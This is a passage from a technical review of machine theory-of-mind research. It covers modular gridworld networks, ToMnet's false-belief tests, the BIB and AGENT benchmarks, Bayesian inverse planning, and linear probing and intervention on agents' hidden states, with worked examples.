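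The researchers trained three copies of the network only on fully informed rivals, then tested them on rivals that knew where the large treat was but were wrong about the small one (Tf). The copies' accuracies on this test had a standard deviation of 24%, while the average standard deviation across all the tests was under 3%. The copies seem to have learned different rules by chance from the same kind of data.

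Michelson and colleagues also looked for, but did not find, a pattern from the chimpanzee studies, in which subordinates failed when the rival knew about one piece of food but not the other. If networks shared this difficulty, training on mixed cases such as Tf should help more with uniform cases such as Tt than the other way round. Instead, with a rival present, networks trained on uniform cases were on average 10.2% more accurate on mixed cases than networks trained on mixed cases were on uniform ones, although the results varied widely.

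The last experiment came closest to Penn and Povinelli's design. Michelson and colleagues trained the network on every trial without a rival and on trials with a fully informed rival, which correspond to stages 1 and 2, then tested it on the other belief states. It did not generalise well to any combination in which the rival was uninformed or misinformed. They trained further networks the same way, but replaced the fully informed rival with a different combination. Accuracy was close to perfect where the same size of treat was usually right, and low elsewhere.

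Nf was the hardest combination to transfer to, and every network that had not trained on it did poorly. In Nf trials the rival goes to a box that does not hold the small treat but may hold the large one, as in the worked example. The rival picks the best treat by accident in 34.5% of these trials, compared with 20% or fewer for every other combination. A network therefore can't do well by always preferring the large treat or always preferring the small one.

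Michelson and colleagues conclude that their network mostly picked up "shallow mechanical patterns" and did not learn to draw correct inferences or act on them. The evidence supports this description of what the network learned, but it doesn't show that the network couldn't have learned more. In training that matched stages 1 and 2, the opaque wall never affected the right answer, so nothing in the data favoured belief tracking over the simple rule based on whether a rival is present.

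Penn and Povinelli's test assumes that the subject already knows that hidden objects still exist and understands something about gaze. Stages 1 and 2 check that the animal applies this knowledge and are not meant to teach it. A chimpanzee has an advantage here over a randomly initialized network, which starts without any of this knowledge.

One of the training sets partly met this objection. It included rivals that were right about both treats, wrong about both, or unaware of both. A network had to take the wall into account in some way to master these trials, because the rival's view now affected which box was best. Networks trained on this set still struggled with Nf, so this experience was not enough for them to handle a rival that was ignorant of one treat and mistaken about the other.

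### Replacing one module at a time

If a network outputs only its choice of box, a wrong choice doesn't show which step failed. The network may have missed that the wall was up, worked out the wrong belief, or predicted the rival's choice correctly and then made a poor choice of its own. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) separates these steps by dividing the player into modules. One chain of modules works out, from the player's own view, where the treats appear, where they must be now, and which box to choose. A matching chain does the same for the rival, and other modules detect whether a rival is present and when the wall blocks its view. The player's decision module combines its own beliefs with the rival's predicted choice.

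They first wrote every module by hand. The belief module gives an observation at time step *t* a weight of *e*^(2*t*), so later observations count for more. If the small treat appears in box 4 at step 2 and in box 2 at step 4, the later observation outweighs the earlier one by *e*⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the player correctly believes that the treat is in box 2. For a rival whose view was blocked at step 4, only the earlier observation counts, so the same calculation produces the false belief that the treat is in box 4.

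This hand-written player reached 100% accuracy on all four of the test sets:

| Test set | Trials it contains |
|---|---|
| Solo | No rival |
| Informed | A rival that knows where both treats are |
| ToM-Simple | A rival that sees no swaps and has missed either the large treat or both treats |
| ToM-Complex | All other belief states, including every false belief |

ToM-Simple has no counterpart in Penn and Povinelli's design. Michelson and colleagues added it because the earlier training included only absent and fully informed rivals, so a player had no experience of how a less informed rival behaves.

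To check that every module was necessary, they replaced each in turn with random output. Making the player's decision random reduced its accuracy to 20%, the chance level with five boxes. Randomizing the module for the rival's view, beliefs or decision left the player perfect on Solo, where there is no rival to consider, but lowered its accuracy elsewhere. On ToM-Complex, randomizing the module for the rival's view caused the largest drop.

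Michelson and colleagues then replaced the hand-written modules with neural networks, usually one at a time. Training was again supervised, but the only feedback was the correct box at the end, so no module received the correct value for its own output. The training sets were cumulative: Solo alone, then Solo and Informed, then those two with ToM-Simple, and finally everything. For each case, the researchers trained twenty copies and tested the three that best fitted the validation data, so the results reflect the best training runs rather than a typical one.

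When the training included every kind of trial, almost all versions scored above 98%. When it included fewer kinds, performance differed widely between modules. The network that located the treats for the player generalised well from any of the training sets. The network that inferred the player's own beliefs scored lower, at 88%, even though Solo contains the same patterns of swaps as the harder sets.

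The network that determined when the rival's view was blocked was the weakest, though it only had to read from the grid whether the wall was up at each of the five steps. With this network and hand-written versions of every other module, the player chose correctly in only 40–52% of ToM-Complex trials after training on the simpler sets. Michelson and colleagues take this as confirmation that judging what another agent sees is a core difficulty in learning theory of mind.

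The results of training on Solo and Informed have a less interesting explanation. The module's output makes no difference when there is no rival, and a module that always indicates a clear view gives the right answer when the rival knows everything. Training on ToM-Simple is a better test because a blocked view does change the right choice there, and accuracy on ToM-Complex still stayed in the same range. But the network may also have been hard to train. Even with training on all the trials, no copy of the rival's "perception" module, which is probably the same module under another name, fully mastered all four sets.

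More encouragingly, the network for the rival's beliefs was trained on ToM-Simple, which contains no false beliefs, and generalised to ToM-Complex, which contains them. A network can therefore learn to work out a false belief without training on one, at least when a hand-written module supplies information about when the rival could see. This also complicates the researchers' general finding that modules for the player generalise better than modules for the rival, since the player's belief module was one of the weaker ones.

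### Using oneself as a model for the other

The matching chains let Michelson and colleagues test *simulation theory*, the idea from psychology that people understand others by running their own mental processes as if they were in the other person's place. The main alternative, "theory theory", holds that children build a theory of how minds work and revise it through experience, as scientists do. In a network, the natural equivalent of simulation is *parameter sharing*, where the same connections process the player's information and the rival's. Whatever the player learns about forming its own beliefs then applies automatically to the rival's beliefs.

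The researchers compared three arrangements of the player's and the rival's modules. "Split" networks kept them separate. "Shared" networks used the same connections for both and learned from both. "Detached" networks also used the same connections but learned only from the player's side. Neither form of sharing generalised better than separate modules for locating treats or forming beliefs. Sharing improved generalisation only marginally for decisions and when all the modules were shared. No arrangement consistently generalised well to ToM-Complex.

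One reason could be that the player always sees every event, so it has no experience of forming beliefs from incomplete information, which its rival does constantly. To compensate, Michelson and colleagues randomly hid up to half of the player's own observations during training and gave it five differently masked versions of each trial. An extra module combined the resulting beliefs, which might contradict each other. This improved the networks that located treats but did not reliably help the others, and it sometimes kept them from mastering even the training trials. Sharing parameters was therefore not enough, even when the player had some experience of uncertainty.

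An agent can also gain such experience by changing places with its rival. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) includes this role reversal among its methods. Similarly, scrub-jays that have stolen food are more likely to move their own food after a competitor has watched them hide it. They may be projecting their own experience onto the competitor, but Michelson and colleagues point out that models without theory of mind can also explain this behavior.

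The modular results apply to simple feedforward modules. Michelson and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks or transformers, the type of network behind most language models, might generalise better about sequences of events. They also point out that only the rival's final belief affected the answer, so the networks had little reason to learn how beliefs develop. The benchmark also doesn't distinguish knowledge from beliefs that are true by accident, as when the treats swap places twice while the rival cannot see. Children find such cases difficult in a different way from false beliefs.

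Other networks have generalised to unfamiliar belief states. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a transformer trained only on questions about what one character believes. The researchers then asked about nested beliefs in the same scene: Oliver's belief about Jack's belief, or Jack's belief about Oliver's belief about Bob's belief. They found that the network could generalise to these questions without learning any additional skill. This network did not learn from reward either. The comparison with Standoff is loose because the transformer's training already required it to separate what a character believes from what is true, and the new questions extended that step. In the Standoff training that matched stages 1 and 2, the network could get every answer right without separating the two.

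## Networks that watch and predict other agents

ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind*, only predicts what another agent will do, whereas the Standoff networks had to use what they inferred about a rival to choose a box. Both were trained on correct answers, but many of the agents ToMnet observed were trained with deep reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore test whether the behaviour of such agents reveals their goals and what they have seen, and whether a network can learn to infer this by observing them.

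### How ToMnet works

ToMnet receives recordings of one agent at a time on an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. The recordings cover several of the agent's past episodes and the current episode up to some moment. They show the whole grid and every action, but not the agent's identity, its rewards or how far it can see.

Three smaller networks, which train together, process this information. The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds up the lists:

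*e*_char = *f*(episode 1) + *f*(episode 2) + …

This sum is the character embedding. It can carry information about lasting traits, such as which object the agent prefers. The mental-state net summarises the current episode in a similar way, taking the character embedding into account:

*e*_mental = *g*(current episode so far, *e*_char)

The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the grid. It outputs the probability of each of five actions, the probability that the agent will consume each object by walking onto it, and the successor representation, a map of where the agent will probably spend its time.

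Training reduces the sum of three errors:

*L* = −log *π̂*(*a*) − Σₖ log *p*(*c*ₖ) − Σ_γ Σ_s *SR*_γ(*s*) log *ŜR*_γ(*s*)

In the first term, *a* is the action the agent took and *π̂*(*a*) is the probability ToMnet gave it. The term is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 0.11 if it was 90%. The second term does the same for *c*ₖ, which records whether the agent consumed object *k*. The third compares the predicted map with the squares *s* that the agent later visited, for three values of *γ*, which sets how much the distant future counts. No term measures goals or beliefs, so if the embeddings come to carry information about them, it is because that information improves the predictions.

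### The agents it watched

The simplest agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five actions. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single action, while in another most agents mixed the five actions. After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer would assign a probability of about 96% to it stepping left again in the first population, and 25% in the second. ToMnet learned to approximate such predictions without being given the formula.

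The next agents were algorithmic. Each had a favourite among four objects and planned the best route to it, but a fifth of them incurred such a high penalty for each step that they usually took the closest object instead. One past episode was often enough for ToMnet to tell the two types apart. It predicted that an agent that had gone out of its way to reach a distant object would seek the same object from anywhere on the grid, and that an agent that had taken the closest object would take a nearby one again.

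The deep reinforcement learning agents were of three kinds: blind agents with memory, agents that saw a 5-by-5 area around them but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. Without either embedding, its action error on the test agents was 1.12, which corresponds to giving the right action a probability of about 33%. With both embeddings, the error fell to 0.73, or about 48%. When the researchers swapped the embeddings between agents, the error rose to 2.02, or about 13%, which is worse than guessing. This simple intervention shows that the predictions depend on the embeddings.

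One version of ToMnet sorted the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

However, the test agents were similar to the training agents. They came from 30 networks with new random starting points, and the researchers made four versions of each by relabelling the objects. They belonged to the same three kinds and did the same task on the same sort of grid. The test therefore shows that ToMnet can predict new individuals, which is a weaker result than predicting new kinds of agent or new situations.

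### The gridworld Sally-Anne test

In the false-belief test, the watched agents could see and remember, and they had to reach a subgoal before going to their preferred object. In 10% of cases, the other four objects instantly swapped places when the agent stepped on the subgoal. If the swap happened outside the agent's view, its next move did not change, which Rabinowitz and colleagues took as the sign of a false belief.

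The researchers first built a scene by hand in which an agent that preferred the blue object saw it and was then forced to walk away from it to the subgoal. They compared the agent's probability of turning back with and without a swap that moved the object. When the object's old location was within two squares of the subgoal, the agent could see that the object had gone, and the probability dropped sharply. When the location was farther away, the probability stayed the same. ToMnet could see the swap in both cases. An observer that confused its own information with the agent's would have predicted a change in both, but ToMnet predicted the agents' actual behavior.

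The researchers then examined swaps in ordinary mazes. For each one, they calculated how far the swap shifted the agent's real action probabilities and how far it shifted ToMnet's predictions. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* holds the action probabilities without a swap, *Q* those with a swap, and *M* the average of the two, then

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

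With base-2 logarithms, the divergence lies between 0 and 1. If an agent would turn left with probability 90% and right with probability 10%, and a swap reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.53. If the swap changes nothing, the divergence is 0. The simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence gave similar results but was less stable when one of the probabilities was close to zero.

Both the real and the predicted shifts were larger for nearby swaps than for distant ones. But ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to what the agents could see, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. It rightly predicted that agents would correct their course later, after a swap they had not seen. When agents' fields of view ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, it inferred from their past behaviour how far each could see.

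As a control, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another ToMnet on recordings of the same agents in which no swaps occurred. Surprisingly, the curves looked much the same, so ToMnet did not need examples of agents missing a swap. They concluded that a theory of mind that includes false beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world. They called ToMnet's design very straightforward and did not credit it for the result.

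The shortcut that Aru and colleagues suggested for simulated false-belief tests, using positions and distances, could explain part of this. ToMnet could have learned that an agent's next move depends mostly on nearby objects, and that the range varies between agents. A distant swap would then barely change its prediction, whether or not it represented where the agent believed the object was. It could have learned this rule from training without swaps, since nearby objects presumably affect the next move more in ordinary episodes. The rule would also fit the lack of a sharp limit. Ruling it out would require testing swaps that are close to the agent but hidden from it, for instance behind a wall.

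A later version of ToMnet predicted agents' beliefs directly. The researchers gave the watched agents an extra output that estimated which of the 121 squares each object was on, or whether it was absent. ToMnet then learned to predict these estimates from the agents' behaviour. Its predictions reflected that agents with narrower fields of view hold more false beliefs. The distance rule explains this less easily, because ToMnet has to assign each object a location. But the training data included the agents' belief states, so ToMnet did not learn to represent beliefs from behaviour alone. The agents' estimates were also only a readout from the memory their policy used, and did not themselves cause the agents' actions.

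ToMnet has an easier task than an agent that must deal with others while pursuing its own reward. Because it sees the whole grid, it never has to work out what someone else knows that it does not, and because it takes no actions, the experiments cannot show whether an agent would use such predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues listed limiting the observer's view and building the observer into an acting agent as future work. ToMnet also needs far more data than a child does. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet used 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned this way would need around 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

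### Scenes that differ from training

Two benchmarks from 2021 test observers on less familiar scenes. Both borrow a method from infant research, which relies on the fact that infants tend to look longer at unexpected events. The observer watches an agent behave consistently, then sees an expected and an unexpected ending. It passes if its prediction error is larger for the unexpected ending, so random guessing would score 50%. Both benchmarks test the ability to infer goals and preferences, but not the harder ability to infer false beliefs.

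*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) trains an observer on separate skills and then tests them in combination. In some training episodes, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In others, it repeatedly chooses one of two objects right beside it. In the test, the agent crosses the grid to the object it prefers. That object stays in roughly the same place for eight introductory trials, and then the two objects switch places. The observer should expect the agent to follow its preferred object to the new location.

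Gandhi and colleagues tried three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. Two scored about 48% because they tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had preferred before. The third scored only 26.3% because it had learned to link the agent's preference to a place, so it usually predicted the wrong ending. According to *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), a 2023 study that compared infants with such models found that infants expected agents to pursue objects, while the models often expected them to pursue locations.

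The networks did much better at predicting that an agent would take a short path, but two of them predicted this just as strongly for agents that had been taking pointless detours. In another task, a barrier sometimes blocked the agent's way to its goal, and the agent had to fetch a key to remove it. The networks scored almost 99% or more when there was no barrier, but only 47–63% when there was one. If the networks always predicted that the agent would go straight to its goal, that would explain both results.

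*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) used 3D animations with walls, ramps and gaps, and adapted ToMnet to them as ToMnet-G. On the kinds of trial it had trained on, ToMnet-G was 90% accurate, close to the 91% of a single human observer, but some of its correct answers came from a shortcut. In two of the four types of preference trial, the less preferred object was also harder to reach, and ToMnet-G scored 100% by expecting the agent to avoid the difficult obstacle. In the other two types, where both objects took equal effort to reach, it scored 57% and 67%.

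ToMnet-G's accuracy fell to 65% when Shu and colleagues held out one type of trial at a time, and to 71% when they held out a whole scenario. One held-out type had an unexpected ending in which the agent passed straight through a wall. ToMnet-G ranked the endings correctly in only 5% of these trials, so it seems to have learned to expect the straightest path and ignored the wall.

### Inverse planning

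Both benchmarks have also served to test *Bayesian inverse planning*, which starts from a model of how an agent plans and works backwards from its actions to its goals. *AutoToM* (2025) describes it as inference about hidden mental states under the assumption that the agent acts rationally. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal *g* after an action *a*:

*P*(*g* | *a*) = *P*(*a* | *g*) *P*(*g*) / Σ *P*(*a* | *g*′) *P*(*g*′)

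*P*(*g*) is the probability of the goal before the action, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The planning model supplies *P*(*a* | *g*), the probability of the action for an agent with that goal. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used a standard choice:

*P*(*a* | *g*) = exp(*βQ*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*a*′))

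Here *Q*(*a*) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with action *a*, and *β* is the agent's efficiency. At *β* = 0 the agent moves at random, and at higher values it wastes fewer steps.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with an apple three steps to its left and a banana three steps to its right. It can step left or right, each step costs 1, and *β* = 1. If it wants the apple, stepping left leads to a total cost of 3, and stepping right leads to a cost of 5, because the agent has to come back. The probability of a step left is then *e*⁻³/(*e*⁻³ + *e*⁻⁵) = 0.88. If it wants the banana, the probability is 0.12. An observer that starts with no opinion gives each goal 50%, so after one step left:

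*P*(apple | left) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

A second step left raises this to 98%. If the agent's earlier choices had led the observer to start at 80% for the banana, one step left would raise the probability of the apple to only 65%.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* explains that researchers have extended the method to beliefs by assuming that the agent plans with only partial information. If the observer knows that the agent wants the banana, but not where the agent thinks it is, one step left gives an 88% probability that the agent believes the banana is on the left, even if the observer can see it on the right. But if the observer knows neither the goal nor the belief, it cannot tell from this step whether the agent wants the apple or wants the banana and is wrong about its location. The observer needs other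 evidence, such as the agent's past choices or what the agent could see.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also let their model learn each agent's efficiency and preferences across trials, which the networks tested on BIB had largely failed to do. Shu and colleagues combined inverse planning with a physics simulator. The table compares both models with the ToMnet-style networks.

| Test | ToMnet-style networks | Inverse planning |
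|---|---|---|
| AGENT: familiar types of trial | 90% | 96% |
| AGENT: one type held out | 65% | 94% |
| AGENT: one scenario held out | 71% | 94% |
| BIB: preference for an object | 26.3–48.3% | 99.7% |
| BIB: preferences of different agents | 48.2–50.3% | 99.2% |
| BIB: preferred object out of reach | 74.0–81.6% | 99.7% |
| BIB: efficient paths | 82.5–88.8% | 96.0% |
| BIB: actions as means to a goal | 67.0–79.9% | 98.5% |

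The gap is large, but the inverse planners had a lot of help. Both had built-in assumptions that goals are objects and that agents weigh costs. The model for BIB also assumed that keys open locks and that agents give up on objects they cannot reach. It received the positions of everything in the scene, while the video network had only images. On AGENT, both methods had exact information about the scene, so the comparison there is fairer. The results show that a model with the right assumptions can handle unfamiliar scenes, but not how a network could learn those assumptions from experience, as an agent trained on reward would have to.

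### Observer networks since 2024

Later networks have closed part of the gap on BIB. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, combined a network that represents the objects in a scene and their relations with a transformer that summarises the introductory trials. Their model set new records on three of the five tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9%. These must be records for neural networks, since the inverse planner had already scored at least 96% on every task. Unlike earlier networks, their model could link preferences to particular agents, and it was better at telling efficient agents from inefficient ones.

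Another problem is where an observer would get examples of others' beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues had taken them directly from the watched agents, which is impossible with people. In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024), Bianco, Rigato and colleagues proposed that an agent could record its own beliefs while it acts and train its observer network on those. They simulated this with a planning program that searched a grid for a target but could see only a 5-by-5 area. The observer saw the whole grid and had to predict which of four identical objects was the target. One version of the observer also learned to predict the program's beliefs.

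The version that predicted beliefs had the best accuracy on new maps, at 72.43%. Learning beliefs helped most with moderate amounts of training, but never by more than 1.89 percentage points overall. The gain reached about 7 points (58.17% against 51.11%) when the program could not yet see its target, which is when beliefs should matter most. However, the network did not feed its belief prediction into its target prediction. Bianco and colleagues think the extra task helped by regularising the network, that is, discouraging it from memorising its examples.

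They also tested the observer on actors unlike the one it had learned from. It remained fairly accurate when the actor planned less thoroughly, though accuracy fell as the difference grew. It did worse with slower actors but not with faster ones. All of these actors were variants of the same program, so the test gives little evidence of how well the observer would predict a different kind of mind.

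Other researchers have tried to combine the flexibility of networks with the explicit beliefs and goals of inverse planning. *AutoToM* starts from inverse planning and uses a program to propose and adjust a model of the agent automatically, so researchers do not have to write one for each problem. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network. Its simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat. All are open, but some pedestrians believe that up to five are closed. The network uses a pedestrian's past walks to estimate what the pedestrian wants and which places it believes are open. A final part then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current walk, without direct access to the past walks.

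Doering and colleagues trained the network on 15 pedestrians, with their true preferences and beliefs as labels. They then tested it on new pedestrians and on two combinations of false beliefs absent from training. The figures below are for complete walks, and a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

| Test | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations of beliefs | 55.56% | 56.88% |
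| New combinations of beliefs | 51.87% | 55.90% |

The structured network's accuracy did not drop with new pedestrians, and it dropped by less than 4 percentage points with new beliefs. A matching network, which learned from the same labels but could also use the past walks directly, reached only about 44% on the new combinations. An inverse planner with an accurate model of how the pedestrians move reached 94%, although the structured network did about as well when both had seen only half the walk.

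Generalisation has thus improved, but no single figure shows by how much. ToMnet-G lost 19 to 25 points on unfamiliar trials, compared with less than 4 for the structured network. These losses are not directly comparable, because ToMnet-G faced new physical situations, whereas the pedestrians stayed on the same map and only the places they believed closed changed. Results on BIB are more comparable because the benchmark stayed the same. Performance there improved on three of five tasks, and the gains concern goals and preferences.

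The structured network is still weakest at inferring beliefs. It scored 33.3% on F1, which combines the share of believed-closed places it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Assuming that every pedestrian believes everything is open would score 0%. When Doering and colleagues edited the network's belief estimate so that the true destination counted as closed, the predicted probability of that destination halfway through the walk fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. When they removed the belief part, the network predicted destinations about as well as before.

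## Reading and altering what the network represents about others

Doering and colleagues could edit their network's belief estimate because they had built a separate part to hold it. An agent trained on reward alone has no such part. If its network represents what another agent wants or believes, that information is mixed in with the rest of the hidden state, and researchers have to look for it, usually with linear probes. To learn whether the agent uses the information, they then have to change it and see what the agent does.

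### Fitting a linear probe

Researchers first freeze the trained agent, so that it stops learning, and let it play many episodes. At each time step they record the hidden state *h*, which is a list of numbers such as the activity of 128 units. They label each recording with the fact of interest, for example which of three landmarks another agent reached in the end. Then they fit a classifier that computes a score for each possible answer *k*:

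*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ holds one weight for each number in *h*, the dot stands for the weighted sum of those numbers, and *b*ₖ is a constant. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 67%, 24% and 9%. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights until the correct answers get high probabilities, and leaves the agent's own network unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new episodes. They should hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps in an episode are so alike that a probe could get a test step right just by having been trained on the one before it.

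Researchers use a simple probe because a more powerful classifier might infer the other agent's goal from positions stored in the hidden state. Its success would then be weak evidence that the probed agent had computed the goal.

### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2023), in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, applied this method to a cooperative task. Three agents and three landmarks start at random places in an open space, and the agents have 25 time steps to spread out so that each landmark has an agent on it. The reward at each step is

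*r* = −Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ − *c*

where *d*ᵢⱼ measures how far agent *j* is from landmark *i*, and *c* counts the collisions at that step. The reward is therefore highest when every landmark has an agent close by and nobody collides. Nothing in the task assigns landmarks to agents, so they have to divide them up.

Each agent's network receives 14 numbers, which give its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It has two hidden layers of 128 units each and no memory. Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG, an algorithm that uses information about all the agents during training but gives each policy only its own agent's observation. They defined an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark, and labelled each recording with the landmark that the other agent covered at the final step. They recorded 4,000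 episodes and fitted separate probes for each of the 25 steps.

The agents had favourite landmarks, which made the probes' results hard to interpret. The table shows one training run, and the other runs were similar. The third column covers the 48% of episodes in which each landmark ended up with exactly one agent. For the last column, the researchers replaced the agent's two partners with programs that each always went to their own fixed landmark, leaving only one for the agent.

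| Agent | Landmark | How often the agent covered it with its usual partners | How often the team succeeded when it was the only one left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74% | 65% |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 78% |

A probe that always predicted "landmark 3" for agent 3, regardless of the hidden state, would be right in 99% of the counted episodes. The other agents also had little need to infer anything about agent 3, since they could leave landmark 3 to it. This arrangement worked only among agents that had trained together. The fixed partners were completely reliable, so an agent placed with them only had to go to the one landmark left. Yet success fell to between 2% and 5% when that landmark was one the agent almost never chose. When it was the agent's favourite,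 success exceeded the 48% achieved with its usual partners.

Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each training episode to remove the favourites. The order determines which numbers in an observation describe which partner, so an agent could no longer assume that the partner in a given position would take a given landmark. Averaged over five training runs, success with the fixed partners rose from 31.0% to 40.4%. Success with the usual partners fell from 55.2% to 43.0%, though this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier researchers had recommended training a group of different policies for each position to counter overfitting to partners. This method left the favourites in place and did not improve success with the fixed partners (29.5%).

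The main probing results come from the shuffled agents. Probes on the first hidden layer identified another agent's final landmark with 55–80% accuracy, depending on the step, compared with 33% for guessing. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) reported 50–70% in an earlier version with the same title. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and accuracy stayed close to 33% for probes on the raw observations or the agent's actions. An agent's own final landmark was generally easier to decode than its partners'.

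Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents learn to model one another's intentions, although they called this intention reading simplistic. They argued that the first layer must transform the observation to make the intentions explicit, because a linear probe could decode them from that layer but not from the input.

The first layer may represent which landmark each agent is near rather than what the agent intends, and the evidence fits this simpler description equally well. The probes beat chance at the first step, before any agent had moved and could have revealed a plan. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that this may come from assuming that each agent goes to the closest landmark. The same assumption could explain the later steps. The network has no memory, and its input contains the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so it never has any information about which way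 they are moving. The probes must therefore become more accurate over the episode because the agents get closer to where they will end up.

That would also explain why the probes failed on the raw observations, since a linear probe cannot compare distances. Suppose another agent stands at 0 on a line, with landmark 1 at *u* and landmark 2 at *v*. A linear probe computes *s* = *pu* + *qv* + *t* and predicts landmark 1 if *s* is positive. Landmark 1 is closer when (*u*, *v*) is (1, 3) or (−1, −3), so both scores must be positive. They add up to 2*t*, so *t* must be positive. Landmark 2 is closer at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), so both of these scores must be negative. They also add up to 2*t*, so *t* would have to be negative as well, which is impossible. A linear probe could succeed on a hidden layer that computes distances, even if that layer did not represent anyone's plan.

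The signal could also come from the agent's own plan. If every agent ends up at a different landmark, a probe that detects only the agent's own destination can rule out one of the three landmarks for each partner, which raises the accuracy of a guess from 33% to 50%. The reported accuracies are higher than this, so the agent's own plan cannot fully explain them, but 50% is a fairer baseline than 33% for episodes where the agents succeed. Matiisen and colleagues point out that an agent only needs to infer whether its intended landmark will be free, not which partner goes where, and they offer this as a reason why accuracy never reached 100%.

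### Comparisons that a probe needs

A probe's accuracy means little until researchers compare it with the accuracy they could get without any learned representation of the other agent. At least five comparisons are useful.

| Comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A linear probe on the raw observations | The input already contains the answer in a form that is easy to read |
| A linear probe on an untrained copy of the network | Random connections are enough to make the answer readable |
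| A nonlinear probe on the raw observations | The answer follows from the present scene, for instance from distances |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | Information leaks from the fitting data into the test |
| Equally common answers, or a score that weights all answers equally | A constant guess does well because one answer is so common |

Matiisen and colleagues compared their probes with raw observations and removed most of the imbalance between answers, but they reported no results for an untrained network, a nonlinear probe or shuffled labels. The untrained network would matter most for their conclusion, because a layer of 128 randomly connected units also transforms the observation nonlinearly, and some of those units might make distances easier to read by chance.

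In a network without memory, the hidden state is computed entirely from the current observation, so it cannot contain more information than the observation does. A good enough nonlinear probe on the input will therefore always match a probe on the hidden state, and comparing the two only measures how far the present scene determines the answer. The comparison is more informative when the agent has a memory. If a probe on the memory does better than any probe on the current observation, the agent must have retained something about earlier events, such as where its partner went.

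### Why an agent may not use what a probe can read

Even a probe that passes all these comparisons shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the policy uses it. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, one for whether landmark 2 is free and one for where a particular partner is going. If the later layers multiply the second number by zero, a probe can still decode the partner's destination perfectly, but the number has no effect on what the agent does.

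Matiisen and colleagues found that information about the partners fades towards the network's output. The network may have already used this information to choose an action, or the policy may never have needed it. Similarly, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that when a probe decodes future events from a language model, the model may be anticipating those events, or the information may just be useful for its current prediction.

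The opposite mistake is also possible, because a network may store the same fact more than once. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) describes how a probe could then learn to read one copy while the policy relies on another. A researcher who altered the first copy would see no effect and wrongly conclude that the agent does not use the fact.

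Tucker and colleagues found signs of such copies in an agent that had to avoid obstacles. They split its 128-number hidden state into two halves and estimated how much information each contained about nearby obstacles. Each half contained about 0.7 nats (a nat is a unit of information, and the result of a fair coin flip carries 0.69), but the whole contained only 0.8. The overlap was therefore 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats, so most of the information in one half was also in the other. To make a probe use all the copies, they train it with dropout, which randomly hides part of the hidden state from it.

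### Shifting the hidden state

An intervention uses the probe's weights to change the hidden state. The weights *w* for an answer form a direction, and moving the hidden state along it raises that answer's score:

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

The number *α* sets the size of the shift, and the score rises by *α* times the squared length of *w*. For example, let *h* = (1, −2) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The score is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. With *α* = 2, the new hidden state is (2.2, −0.4) and the score is 1.32 − 0.32 = 1, so the probe's output changes from no to yes.

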